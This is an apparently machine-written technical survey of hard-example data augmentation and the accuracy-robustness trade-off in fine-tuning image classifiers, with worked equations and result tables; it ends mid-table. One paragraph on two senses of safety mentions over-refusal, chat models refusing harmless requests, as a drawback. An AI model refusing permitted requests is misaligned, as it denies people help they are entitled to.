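# Hard-example data augmentation and the robustness trade-off when fine-tuning pretrained models

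## Hard examples, fine-tuning protocols and measures of robustness

Hard-example data augmentation trains a machine-learning model on examples selected because the model does badly on them, or altered to make them harder for it. Ordinary data augmentation adds changed copies of the training data, such as flipped images, to increase its variety. Hard-example methods target the model's errors. They may distort an image until the prediction becomes uncertain, search for a small change that causes a mistake, or collect sentences that earlier models got wrong. Developers often use these methods on a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large, general dataset. They apply them during fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts the model to a particular task.

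Training on hard examples is appealing because fine-tuned models are often less accurate on data from a new source. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, give the example of an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The network correctly classifies 98% of new CIFAR-10 pictures but only 82% of those in STL, a similar collection from another source. Training on harder examples may narrow such gaps, but it can also lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, make the model's confidence less reliable or cause a chat model to refuse harmless requests. Researchers call this combination of gain and loss a robustness trade-off.

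### The classifier and the ways of fine-tuning it

A pretrained classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which is nearly the whole network, turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers, its features. A final linear layer, the head, turns the features into a score for each class. Kumar and colleagues write this as

$$f_{v,B}(x) = v^{\top} g_B(x),$$

where $B$ stands for the parameters of the extractor $g$ and $v$ for those of the head. Pretraining supplies $B$. The head is new, because the task usually has classes of its own, and its values normally start out random. A protocol settles which of these parameters training may change, in what order and with what settings.

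Full fine-tuning (FT) updates $B$ and $v$ together by gradient descent, starting from the pretrained $B$. It usually gives the best accuracy on data like the fine-tuning data. Linear probing (LP) trains only $v$, which takes little compute but cannot adapt the features to the task. LP+FT first trains a linear probe, then runs full fine-tuning from that probe instead of a random head. Earlier researchers had used this sequence as a rule of thumb. Kumar and colleagues recommended it as a guard against feature distortion, in which fine-tuning changes the pretrained features to fit the fine-tuning data and makes them less useful for other data. The trained head already works and needs little correction, so full fine-tuning changes the features less.

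Parameter-efficient fine-tuning sits between the extremes of LP and FT. It keeps the pretrained weights $W_0$ frozen and trains a small addition $\Delta W$, so that a layer computes $W_0x + \Delta Wx$. *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods into additive, reparametrised and selective ones. Adapters are additive and insert small new modules between the existing layers. BitFit is selective and trains only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its output. LoRA is reparametrised and restricts the change in a weight matrix to the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a thin side of 16, it trains 32,000 numbers instead of a million. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists LoRA as the standard choice for language models and the alternatives as niche, rarely used or historical.

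These protocols have also been tested on text. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) reports that on BOSS, a benchmark of text tasks with shifted test sets, LP+FT did better than FT on the shifted data and better than LoRA on the original data.

### What makes an example hard

Difficulty has no agreed definition, as Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Exploring the Learning Difficulty of Data*, but one can compute several measures of it. Let $p_c$ be the probability that the model assigns to class $c$, and let $y$ be the correct class.

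The loss is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives the right class. It is near zero when $p_y$ is close to one and grows without limit as $p_y$ falls to zero. The entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes, regardless of which is right. The margin is the distance from the example to the decision boundary, where the prediction switches from one class to another. A convenient proxy is the probability of the right class minus that of the most probable wrong class.

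Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 for a clean photograph and 0.55 for a blurred copy. The loss rises nearly twelvefold, from 0.05 to 0.60, but accuracy does not change because the prediction is still correct. The last row below shows a case where the model is confidently wrong.

| Probability of the right class | Loss | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
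| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.10 | −0.96 |

Loss, margin and entropy usually agree, as they do on the blur, and Zhu and colleagues call the main families of difficulty measures highly correlated. The three measures disagree on the mistake, which is the hardest of the three examples by loss and margin but the easiest by entropy, because the model's prediction is confident. Entropy needs no label, but loss is the usual measure. *Which Samples Should be Learned First* (2021), a survey of weighting methods, counts ten that rely on loss and one that relies on margin.

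All of these numbers depend on both the example and the model, so the blurred photograph may not be hard for a stronger model. The hardness of a whole augmentation also depends on the model. In *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, Li and Spratling (2023) take a model already trained to resist attacks and divide its accuracy under attack on the plain test set by its accuracy under attack on the augmented test set. If accuracy drops from 50% to 40%, the augmentation has a hardness of 1.25 for that model.

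Hardness is also distinct from diversity, although an augmentation scheme can promote both to some degree. *AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) plotted the features of augmented CIFAR-10 images from three classes. Random mixtures of distortions, which promote diversity, spread each class over a wider region but put few images near the boundaries between classes. Images perturbed to cause errors, which promote hardness, collapsed into a small region around those boundaries.

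### Hard examples and destroyed labels

An example can also have a high loss because its label is wrong. A photograph of a bird in fog is hard, but the label "bird" is still correct. A crop that shows only the branch the bird sat on will also have a high loss, but training on it with the label "bird" teaches the network to call branches birds. *Label Refinery* (2018) describes this as a general problem with random cropping, since the label of the full image is often inaccurate for the crop.

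Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*, measured the damage on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Their standard recipe shifts each 32-pixel image by up to 4 pixels in each direction, so that at least 77% of it stays visible, and gave an error of 20.80%. Widening the range to 16 pixels, with the labels left alone, raised the error by 2.19 points. They then let the label weaken as the image disappeared. With visible share $s$ and a chance level of $p_{\min}$ (0.01 for a hundred classes), the target probability for the original class becomes

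$$p = 1 - (1-p_{\min})(1-s)^2 .$$

An image with three quarters visible gets a target of 0.94, one with a quarter visible gets 0.44, and a blank image gets 0.01, which is appropriate because full occlusion leaves no information about the class. Softening both the targets and the example weights in this way, and drawing crops from a new, even wider distribution, reduced the error to 18.31%. The new distribution alone accounted for only about 0.4 percentage points of the reduction. Severe crops were therefore usable, and much of the harm had come from the labels.

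The formula uses the visible area of the image, even though a crop can lose a small bird while keeping most of the sky. The gain also depends on the type of distortion. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that softened labels gave significant gains across all its datasets only for random crops. With random erasing, they helped on the CIFAR datasets but not on TinyImageNet.

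A single difficulty score cannot separate hard examples from mislabelled ones. Zhu and colleagues note that methods for finding wrong labels generally use the same signals, loss and gradient, as methods for finding hard examples. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) therefore replaces the single score with separate questions, including whether an example looks mislabelled and whether it stays ambiguous even when one knows the label.

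Text has the same problem. Preference data for language models pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one, and a second model can score both. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) observes that when the rejected answer scores far higher, the pair may be noisy or mislabelled. It also finds that this score gap hardly varied between pairs of low, medium and high loss, so the gap is a poor substitute for loss as a measure of difficulty.

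### Four ways of obtaining hard examples

The methods fall into four groups by what the developer does.

1. Transforming inputs means rotating, blurring, cropping or recolouring them, as the schemes RandAugment and AugMix do with randomly drawn operations.
2. Mixing inputs means building one training image out of two, by blending them (MixUp) or pasting a patch of one into the other (CutMix), and mixing their labels to match.
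3. Searching for a worst-case perturbation means computing, from the current model, the small change to an input or its features that most disturbs the prediction, as adversarial training and virtual adversarial training do.
4. Selecting or writing difficult examples means picking out existing data on which a model does badly, or having people or other models compose new cases of that sort.

A random transformation may leave a confident prediction just as confident, so the first two groups only sometimes produce hard examples. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2022), in *Exploring the Design of Adaptation Protocols for Improved Generalization*, accordingly class RandAugment, AugMix, MixUp and CutMix as diversity-promoting, and virtual adversarial training as hardness-promoting. These categories can overlap. For example, AugMax (Wang and colleagues) draws distortions at random, then computes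 the mixture of them that maximises the loss.

### Measuring what improves and what gets worse

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct predictions on new examples from the same source as the fine-tuning data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share correct on examples of the same task from a different source, style or population, such as STL pictures for a model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Each OOD figure applies to only one shift, and a model that classifies sketches well may fail on satellite images from another continent.

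Mean corruption accuracy is a model's accuracy on ID test images that a program has damaged. Trivedi and colleagues average it over 15 corruptions from the benchmark, each at five severities. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts.

Calibration concerns confidence, the probability that a model attaches to its own prediction. Among all predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should be right. Trivedi and colleagues use the root-mean-square calibration error,

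$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\left[\left(\mathbb{P}(Y=\hat{Y}\mid C=c)-c\right)^2\right]},$$

where $C$ is the confidence, $\hat{Y}$ the prediction and $Y$ the true label. Take a model that makes half its predictions at a confidence of 0.9, of which 80% are right, and the other half at 0.6, of which 60% are right. Its error is the square root of $0.5 \times 0.1^2$, or about 0.07. Lower is better. The square hides the direction of the miss, so the figure alone does not distinguish an overconfident model from a timid one.

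Anomaly detection tests whether a model's outputs can flag inputs that belong to none of its classes. For CIFAR-10, Trivedi and colleagues used images of textures, house numbers, indoor and outdoor scenes and several kinds of synthetic noise as anomalies. The score is the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the rate of detected anomalies against the rate of false alarms as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal input, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation.

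The last measure is accuracy on adversarial examples, inputs changed within a small limit so as to make the model err. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which looks for

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{x+\delta \,\in\, \mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)} L(x+\delta, y),$$

the point of highest loss $L$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original image. It takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the image back inside the limit if the step went too far, and repeats. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, allow a budget of 1/255 of the brightness range and take 15 steps of a quarter of that size. A figure for adversarial accuracy means little without such details.

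Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack may miss mistakes that exist. Li and Spratling note that earlier work, using PGD, had credited AutoAugment, an automatically tuned set of transformations, with a large gain in robustness. Under AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks, the gain shrank to half a point (48.71%, against 48.21% for simple flips and crops).

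### Two senses of safety

Research on image classifiers often groups calibration, anomaly detection and resistance to corruption under safety. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) also includes adversarial accuracy. Safety here means reliability, so the model should keep working under poor conditions and be less confident when it fails.

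For language models, "safety" usually refers to the handling of harmful requests. A safe model declines to help with, say, building a weapon, even when the user disguises the request. The usual measure is the share of harmful requests that still get a helpful answer. The matching drawback is over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The two senses of safety have little to do with each other. A chat model that refuses every dangerous request may still be badly overconfident about history dates, so a finding about safety in one literature is not evidence about safety in the other.

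### What a claim of a trade-off needs

Showing a trade-off requires two measures, a common baseline, and a setting that varies while the rest stay fixed. Kumar and colleagues compared linear probing with full fine-tuning, using the same pretrained features and data and varying only whether training could change the features. Averaged across ten distribution shifts, full fine-tuning had higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy than linear probing (85% vs. 83%) but lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy (59% vs. 66%). LP+FT, which applies linear probing and then full fine-tuning, beat full fine-tuning alone by about 1 point ID and 10 points OOD, so the trade-off came from the choice of protocol rather than the task.

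The baseline needs as much scrutiny as the measures. In adversarial training, robustness on test data tends to peak and then decline, so an augmentation can look helpful merely because the baseline was trained for too long. Li and Spratling use a stricter baseline, trained with simple flips and crops and stopped at its most robust checkpoint. Neither Cutout, which blanks out part of an image, nor CutMix improved robustness over this baseline.

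When a setting has many values, results from only the two end points can mislead, so a curve is better. Li and colleagues measured accuracy and adversarial robustness repeatedly during fine-tuning, every 50 steps at first, and drew the Pareto frontier, the set of results at which neither measure can rise without the other falling. The area under this frontier lets researchers compare whole methods, not just their final models.

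A frontier reflects the methods and data used to produce it, so it doesn't show whether better ones could push it outward. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises mixed earlier results on the trade-off between accuracy and adversarial robustness. Tsipras and colleagues showed that the two goals inherently conflict under certain data distributions, and Ilyas and colleagues traced the conflict to features that predict the class well but flip under tiny changes. However, adding unlabelled data to adversarial training has moved the frontier outward.

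## A linear model in which correctly labelled extra data raises error

Augmentation can raise error when the added labels are wrong or the model is too simple to fit the true relationship. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that it can also raise error on ordinary inputs when neither problem is present. The paper studies linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each input feature by a weight and adding up the results. In its setting, every extra training example has its correct target, and one set of weights predicts every target exactly, even for perturbed inputs.

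Correctly labelled extra data can raise error when the model has more weights than the training data can determine. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and the model's predictions on new inputs depend on which set training reaches. Raghunathan and colleagues assume the minimum-norm fit, whose squared weights have the smallest sum. Gradient descent reaches this fit if the weights start at zero.

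### A worked example

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not the paper's own. Suppose the true weights are $(4, 0)$, so the target is four times a useful feature, and a second, irrelevant feature has no effect. The features average zero and are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 10. The expected squared error of a fit $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ is then

$$L(\theta) = 1\cdot(\theta_1 - 4)^2 + 10\cdot\theta_2^2 .$$

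An error in the irrelevant feature's weight raises prediction error ten times as much as an equal error in the other weight, because the irrelevant feature takes larger values.

If the original data constrain neither weight, the minimum-norm fit is $(0,0)$ and its error is 16. Adding one correctly labelled example, $x = (1,1)$ with $y = 4$, forces the weights to sum to 4. The minimum-norm fit splits that sum equally, giving $(2,2)$. The useful feature's weight is now closer to its true value, so its share of the error falls from 16 to 4. But the irrelevant feature's weight was correct and is now off by 2, which adds 40, so the total error rises from 16 to 44.

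Raghunathan and colleagues give the exact condition for an example of this kind. Call the true weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ and the variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. When $a_1$ is more than three times $a_2$, error rises if

$$\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1} > \frac{3a_1 - a_2}{a_1 - 3a_2}.$$

Here the left side is 10 and the right side is 3. The right side is 3 whenever $a_2$ is zero and $a_1$ is positive, so the extra example raises the error only if the irrelevant feature has more than three times the variance of the useful one. If both variances were 1, the same example would halve the error, from 16 to 8.

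The paper proves that error cannot rise if the inputs have equal variance in all directions, or if the augmented data determine every weight. Adding a single example also cannot raise error if it lies along a principal direction of the input distribution. In the illustration, these directions are the two feature axes, so adding $x = (1,0)$ with $y = 4$ gives the correct weights $(4,0)$ and zero error.

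This safe example is as hard as the harmful one. The original fit predicts 0 for both $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and both have a target of 4, so each has a squared loss of 16. Training on the safe example removes the error, while training on the harmful one nearly triples it. A developer therefore cannot determine from loss alone whether a hard example will help.

Raghunathan and colleagues also show the effect in curve fitting. The true function is a staircase, and a few training points lie at the front edges of the lower steps. The smoothest curve through them is a straight line, which follows the whole staircase fairly well. Augmentation adds points slightly further along each step, at the same height because the steps are flat. These points are correctly labelled, but they flatten the curve, which stays flat beyond the last training point while the staircase keeps rising. In one version of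 this problem, the ratio of the augmented fit's error to the original fit's error grows at least as fast as the square of the number of steps.

### Correcting the fit with unlabelled data

The remedy keeps the extra example but changes how the weights are chosen. Among all the weights that fit the training data, it selects those whose predictions on ordinary inputs are closest to the original model's. This distance can be measured with unlabelled inputs, because they are enough to estimate how much each feature varies.

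In the illustration, the rule minimises $\theta_1^2 + 10\theta_2^2$ subject to $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 4$. The solution is $(40/11,\ 4/11)$, or about $(3.64, 0.36)$, with an error of about 1.45. Nearly all of the change is in the useful feature's weight, because changing that weight alters ordinary predictions least.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression this rule never gives a higher ordinary error than the original fit. If the fit must also give the same prediction for every permitted perturbation of an input, its worst-case error equals its ordinary error, the lowest value worst-case error can take. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled inputs, so the variances are known exactly.

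For neural networks, the corresponding method is robust self-training. Three groups had proposed it in 2019 as a way to improve robustness, and one of them included Raghunathan and two co-authors of the 2020 paper. The method has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled data.
2. Use that model to label a large collection of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a robust model on both sets, using clean and perturbed inputs.

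Raghunathan and colleagues tested self-training on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled pictures from Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. They combined it with adversarial training on PGD examples and with TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed copies of an image. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range.

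| Training method | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD adversarial training | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Adding robust self-training to PGD adversarial training recovered 4.5 points of accuracy on clean images and added 12.7 points under attack. The trade-off remained, since ordinary self-training on the same unlabelled images was still 4.6 points more accurate on clean images. The ordinary model's labels appear to matter as well as the extra images, because an earlier method that used those images only to keep predictions stable under perturbation reached 56.5% under attack but only 83.2% on clean images.

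Robust self-training did not lower standard accuracy when the attack budget was smaller. At 2/255, with a smaller network, standard accuracy was 94.63% for the ordinary model, 92.69% with adversarial training and 95.15% with robust self-training. The ordinary model had no unlabelled images, so it may trail robust self-training partly because it had less data.

Training on perturbed images does not always lower standard accuracy, even without robust self-training. Raghunathan and colleagues also trained on images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to about a tenth of their width. Ordinary training gave 94.6% standard accuracy and 0.2% robust accuracy, measured against the worst rotation and shift on a grid. Training on a single random transformation of each image gave 95.1% and 67.7%, while training on the worst of ten random transformations gave 95.0% and 73.9%. Choosing the harder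 transformation therefore raised robust accuracy by about six points and lowered standard accuracy by only 0.1 points. Adding robust self-training raised both accuracies for both kinds of augmentation.

### A conflict that more data cannot remove

Enough extra labelled data would fix the regression, because it would determine every weight. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a classification task in which the conflict between robustness and accuracy persists however much data there is.

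Each label $y$ in the task is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature equals the label with probability $p$, say 0.95. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, each one is nearly useless alone, but their average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation only 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will use that average.

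An attacker who can shift each feature by $2\eta$, here 0.06, can move the average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than 1%. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature, whose values are $+1$ and $-1$, so a classifier using only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

No classifier can have both advantages. To reach 99% accuracy, it must be right on at least four fifths of the 5% of inputs where the strong feature is misleading, and there it has to follow the weak features instead. Now suppose the strong feature is correct and the attacker reverses the weak ones. The input then looks just like a case of the opposite class with a misleading strong feature, so the classifier again follows the weak features and is wrong at least four fifths of the time. Its accuracy under attack is at most $0.95 \times 0.2$, or 19%. In general,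 a classifier with standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

The two results differ in whether an accurate and robust predictor exists. Raghunathan and colleagues assume that one does and that the model class contains it, so the increase in error comes from too little data and a badly matched rule for choosing a fit. No such predictor exists in Tsipras and colleagues' task.

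For images, Raghunathan and colleagues offer people as an example of a predictor that is both accurate and robust, since they recognise a picture correctly despite changes too small to see. Tsipras and colleagues had already questioned that argument, noting that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that pictures of different classes lie well apart in real image datasets. They proved that, given this separation, a classifier whose output changes slowly around each picture could be both accurate and robust, and they blamed the observed trade-off on current training methods. Their result supports the assumption of Raghunathan and colleagues for the benchmarks they studied, but training may not find such a classifier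 even where one exists.

Experiments give conflicting results on how the amount of training data changes the effect of adversarial training on standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced standard accuracy less as the labelled set grew. Tsipras and colleagues found that it improved standard accuracy when data were scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits, and reduced it when data were plentiful. Min and colleagues described a model in which the drop in accuracy first grows and then shrinks with more data, which could fit both results, but according to Raghunathan and colleagues, Min's group checked this only in simulations.

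### Training examples that lack the robust feature

Some training images are hard even without perturbation. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) adapted the strong and weak features to explain how such images affect adversarial training. They submitted the paper in December 2022, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it in February 2025.

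Normal examples in the model have one robust feature, which the attack can weaken but not reverse, and many weak features, which it can reverse. Hard examples have the weak features too, but in place of the robust feature they have a memorisation feature, which represents details specific to the training images. The memorisation feature looks robust during training but is weak on new images.

Adversarial training gives no weight to the weak features. With $m$ normal and $n$ hard training examples, it splits the weight between the robust feature and the memorisation feature in the ratio $m$ to $n$. Lee and colleagues prove that, as $n$ grows, standard accuracy rises on new hard examples and falls on normal ones. Accuracy under attack falls on both.

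The prediction for a normal example is the sign of $w_0x_0 + b$, where $x_0$ is the robust feature, $w_0$ its weight and $b$ a constant. Lee and colleagues assume a fixed, nonzero $b$, which is awkward because the two classes are mirror images and give no reason to favour either. The proof needs this assumption because, if $b$ were zero, reducing $w_0$ would not change the sign as long as it stayed positive, and accuracy on normal examples would stay the same. The predicted change in weight is also small. With 40,000 normal and 10,000 hard examples, their formula puts $w_0$ at 0.97, compared with 1 when there are no hard examples. The model gives a direction for the effect but little reason to expect a large one.

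The direction of the effect matches experiments by Lee and colleagues, who ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often the model misclassified them during training. Removing the hardest 10,000 from adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 51.80% to 53.36% and lowered standard accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the easiest 10,000 lowered accuracy under attack to 49.71% and left standard accuracy almost unchanged. With only the 10,000 hardest images for training, ordinary training still reached 77.60% standard accuracy, but adversarial training reached only 19.92% standard accuracy and 8.68% accuracy under attack, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

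Removing images is a crude remedy, because the benefit began to decline when more than about 20% were removed. In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues kept the images and softened their labels in proportion to difficulty, so the hardest image got the least confident target. They compared this with removing the hardest 10% and with softening every label equally, by the average amount used in the main method.

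| Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Hardest 10% removed | 86.44% | 52.56% |
| All labels softened equally | 86.96% | 51.99% |
| Labels softened by difficulty | 87.13% | 54.03% |

Softening by difficulty raised accuracy under attack by 2.2 points with almost no loss of standard accuracy. Equal softening raised it by only 0.2 points, so most of the benefit came from treating hard images differently. Softening by difficulty also raised the accuracy of robust self-training under attack from 57.26% to 57.81%, but lowered its standard accuracy by 0.4 points.

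### The missing pretrained model

None of these constructed models includes pretraining, so they do not describe fine-tuning directly. The minimum-norm rule corresponds to starting with zero weights, whereas a pretrained model starts with features that may already be useful. The worked regression roughly illustrates the effect of a better start. If the weights begin at $(3.5, 0)$, their error is 0.25. Gradient descent on the same extra example, $x = (1,1)$ with $y = 4$, moves them to $(3.75, 0.25)$ and raises the error to 0.69. The error grows by the same factor of 2.75 as before, but the absolute increase is far smaller.

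Even this version keeps the features fixed, as linear probing does, so it cannot represent feature distortion. The CIFAR-10 experiments trained whole networks, but from scratch. Researchers have since adapted the model of Tsipras and colleagues to fine-tuning. The original constructions also cover only ordinary and worst-case error on a single data source, not calibration or accuracy on data from other sources.

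## Image augmentations compared by hardness, variety and fit to the expected shift

In the regression example, two extra points had the same loss but opposite effects, so hardness alone did not determine whether an example helped. Image augmentation researchers have also studied how varied the altered images are and how closely they resemble the data the model will be used on. Most of these experiments trained networks from scratch, so they provide only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

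### How the methods build an image and its label

RandAugment has two settings, the number of operations per image and their strength. For each image, it draws that number of operations from a fixed list, which includes rotation, shearing and changes of colour or contrast, and applies them in sequence without changing the label. With two operations at strength 9 out of 10, it might rotate a photograph by 27 degrees, out of a maximum of 30, and then remove most of its contrast.

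AugMix also keeps the label, but it blends several altered copies with the original:

1. Make three copies of the image and put each through its own random chain of one to three operations.
2. Blend the three results, using random weights that add up to one.
3. Blend that mixture with the original image, again with a random weight.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 in the original and 140, 60 and 120 in the three altered copies. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a mixture of 112. Averaging this with the original, which gets 60% of the weight, gives a final value of about 105. This last step keeps many AugMix images close to the original even when the alterations are strong. Training usually adds a penalty when the model's predictions differ between an image and two AugMix versions of it.

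MixUp combines two training images and their labels. It draws a share $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)y_2 .$$

When MixUp combines a cat picture and a dog picture with $\lambda = 0.7$, a pixel with brightness 200 in the first and 100 in the second becomes 170, and the target becomes 70% cat and 30% dog. A model that predicts 99% cat and 1% dog has a loss of 1.39 on this mixture. The lowest possible loss is 0.61, which requires predicting 70% cat and 30% dog, so MixUp penalises confident predictions on mixed images.

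CutMix cuts a rectangle out of one image, pastes it over the same place in another, and mixes the two labels in proportion to the area each image covers. A 16-by-16-pixel patch covers a quarter of a 32-by-32-pixel image, so the target is 75% the background image's class and 25% the patch's class. As with random crops, the label can be misleading, because a patch from a dog picture may contain only grass.

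Unlike these four methods, Hard View Pretraining, described in *Beyond Random Augmentations* (2023), uses the model's predictions to choose images. It is a form of self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from unlabelled images by comparing altered views of the same image. The usual procedure draws two random views per image. Hard View Pretraining draws more, runs them all through the current network, computes the loss for every pair (six pairs for four views) and trains only on the pair with the highest loss.

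The candidate views come from the ordinary random transformations, so selecting among them makes training harder without introducing a new kind of distortion. The selection needs more computation because the network must process every view but learns from only two. A pair can also have a high loss because the two crops show no part of the same object, a risk similar to that of destroyed labels.

### Hardness against variety

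Li and Spratling separated hardness from variety in networks they trained adversarially from scratch. They put 12 transformations on a common scale using their hardness ratio, which compares accuracy under attack on plain and augmented test images. For most transformations, they chose seven strengths that matched seven levels of hardness, so a level 3 rotation was about as hard as a level 3 shear. They also held variety fixed. For example, Cutout normally blanks out a different part of the image each time, but they made it blank out the same place throughout training.

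As hardness increased, accuracy went through up to three phases. In the first, accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack both rose. Only some transformations showed this phase, such as the two lowest levels of Cropshift, which cuts out a region of the image and moves it elsewhere in the frame. In the second phase, clean accuracy fell while accuracy under attack continued to rise. In the third, both fell.

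Li and Spratling explain the phases by two opposing effects. Harder images reduce robust overfitting (the decline in test robustness late in adversarial training), and this benefit continued to grow at every level of hardness. But harder images are also more difficult for a network of limited size to fit. As hardness increases, this at first lowers only clean accuracy, but eventually the loss of accuracy outweighs the reduction in overfitting and robustness starts to fall. The point at which this happens depends heavily on the model's capacity, so a strength that suits a large network may be too much for a small one.

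The evidence for the third phase comes mainly from stacks of augmentations, ranging from flips and crops to AutoAugment or a similar random scheme plus a large Cutout. These stacks became more varied as they became harder, so the comparison did not isolate hardness. Li and Spratling reply that variety cannot explain a fall in both kinds of accuracy, because it raised both in their other experiments. That is reasonable, but those experiments tested variety with single transformations, not whole stacks.

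They increased variety in three ways while keeping average hardness about the same:

- Drawing from a pool of up to ten types of transformation raised both kinds of accuracy as the pool grew, especially at higher hardness.
- Letting Cutout and Cropshift act anywhere in the image, instead of in one fixed place, also raised both, at almost every level of hardness.
- Drawing the strength from a wider range raised clean accuracy for almost all transformations, but improved accuracy under attack clearly only for Cutout, Cropshift and rotation.

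Li and Spratling then built a scheme that maximises variety and tunes hardness by a search. It flips each image, applies Cropshift, makes one colour or shape change and erases a random region, each with its own probability. In their 2023 comparison, it was the only augmentation that clearly improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack over a baseline of simple flips and crops with early stopping.

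In *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, Modas (2022) reported a trade-off between accuracy and robustness to common corruptions, such as blur and noise, rather than to attacks. His scheme, PRIME, draws random transformations from simple families that alter an image's geometry, colours or spatial frequencies, then mixes the results. He also showed that the choice of mixing method matters when synthesising corrupted images.

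A drop in clean accuracy does not by itself show that an augmentation is making the model more robust. In Li and Spratling's third phase, weakening the augmentation could improve both clean accuracy and robustness.

### Covering the neighbourhood of each image

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) argues that the most important property of an augmentation is whether it produces many images very close to the original. The argument concerns flat minima, which are parameter settings where small changes hardly alter the network's loss. Earlier work had linked flat minima to better performance on new data.

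The argument starts from the observation that a change in the input can have the same effect as a change in the parameters. In the one-parameter model $f(x) = \theta x$, with $\theta = 2$ and $x = 3$, the output is 6. Raising $x$ to 3.3 gives 6.6, and so does raising $\theta$ to 2.2. Yoo and Yoon extend this correspondence to neural networks. If an augmentation can produce every image within some radius $\gamma$ of the original, a network with low loss on all those images also has low loss over a corresponding region of parameters. The result is a bound on the error $E_T$ on shifted data, which in simplified form is

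$$E_T < \hat{E}_{\text{aug}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Div}(D,T) + C(\gamma).$$

Here $\hat{E}_{\text{aug}}$ is the error on the augmented training data, $\mathrm{Div}(D,T)$ measures how far the shifted data $T$ differ from the training source $D$, and $C(\gamma)$ shrinks as the radius grows. No augmentation can reduce $\mathrm{Div}(D,T)$, so when the shift is large the bound may give little information about actual error.

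The assumption is also hard to meet, because a 32×32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, and rotations, colour changes and blends vary them in only a few ways. These augmentations therefore cannot produce every nearby image. Yoo and Yoon checked how far augmented images lay from their originals, but not whether they covered all directions.

They compared AugMix, RandAugment, PixMix, DeepAugment and StyleAugment. PixMix blends images with patterned pictures such as fractals, while DeepAugment and StyleAugment pass images through another network to change their appearance. The table gives results for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-100.

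| Augmentation | Augmented images within a distance of 0.5 | Clean accuracy | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | – | 64.8% | 59.1% |
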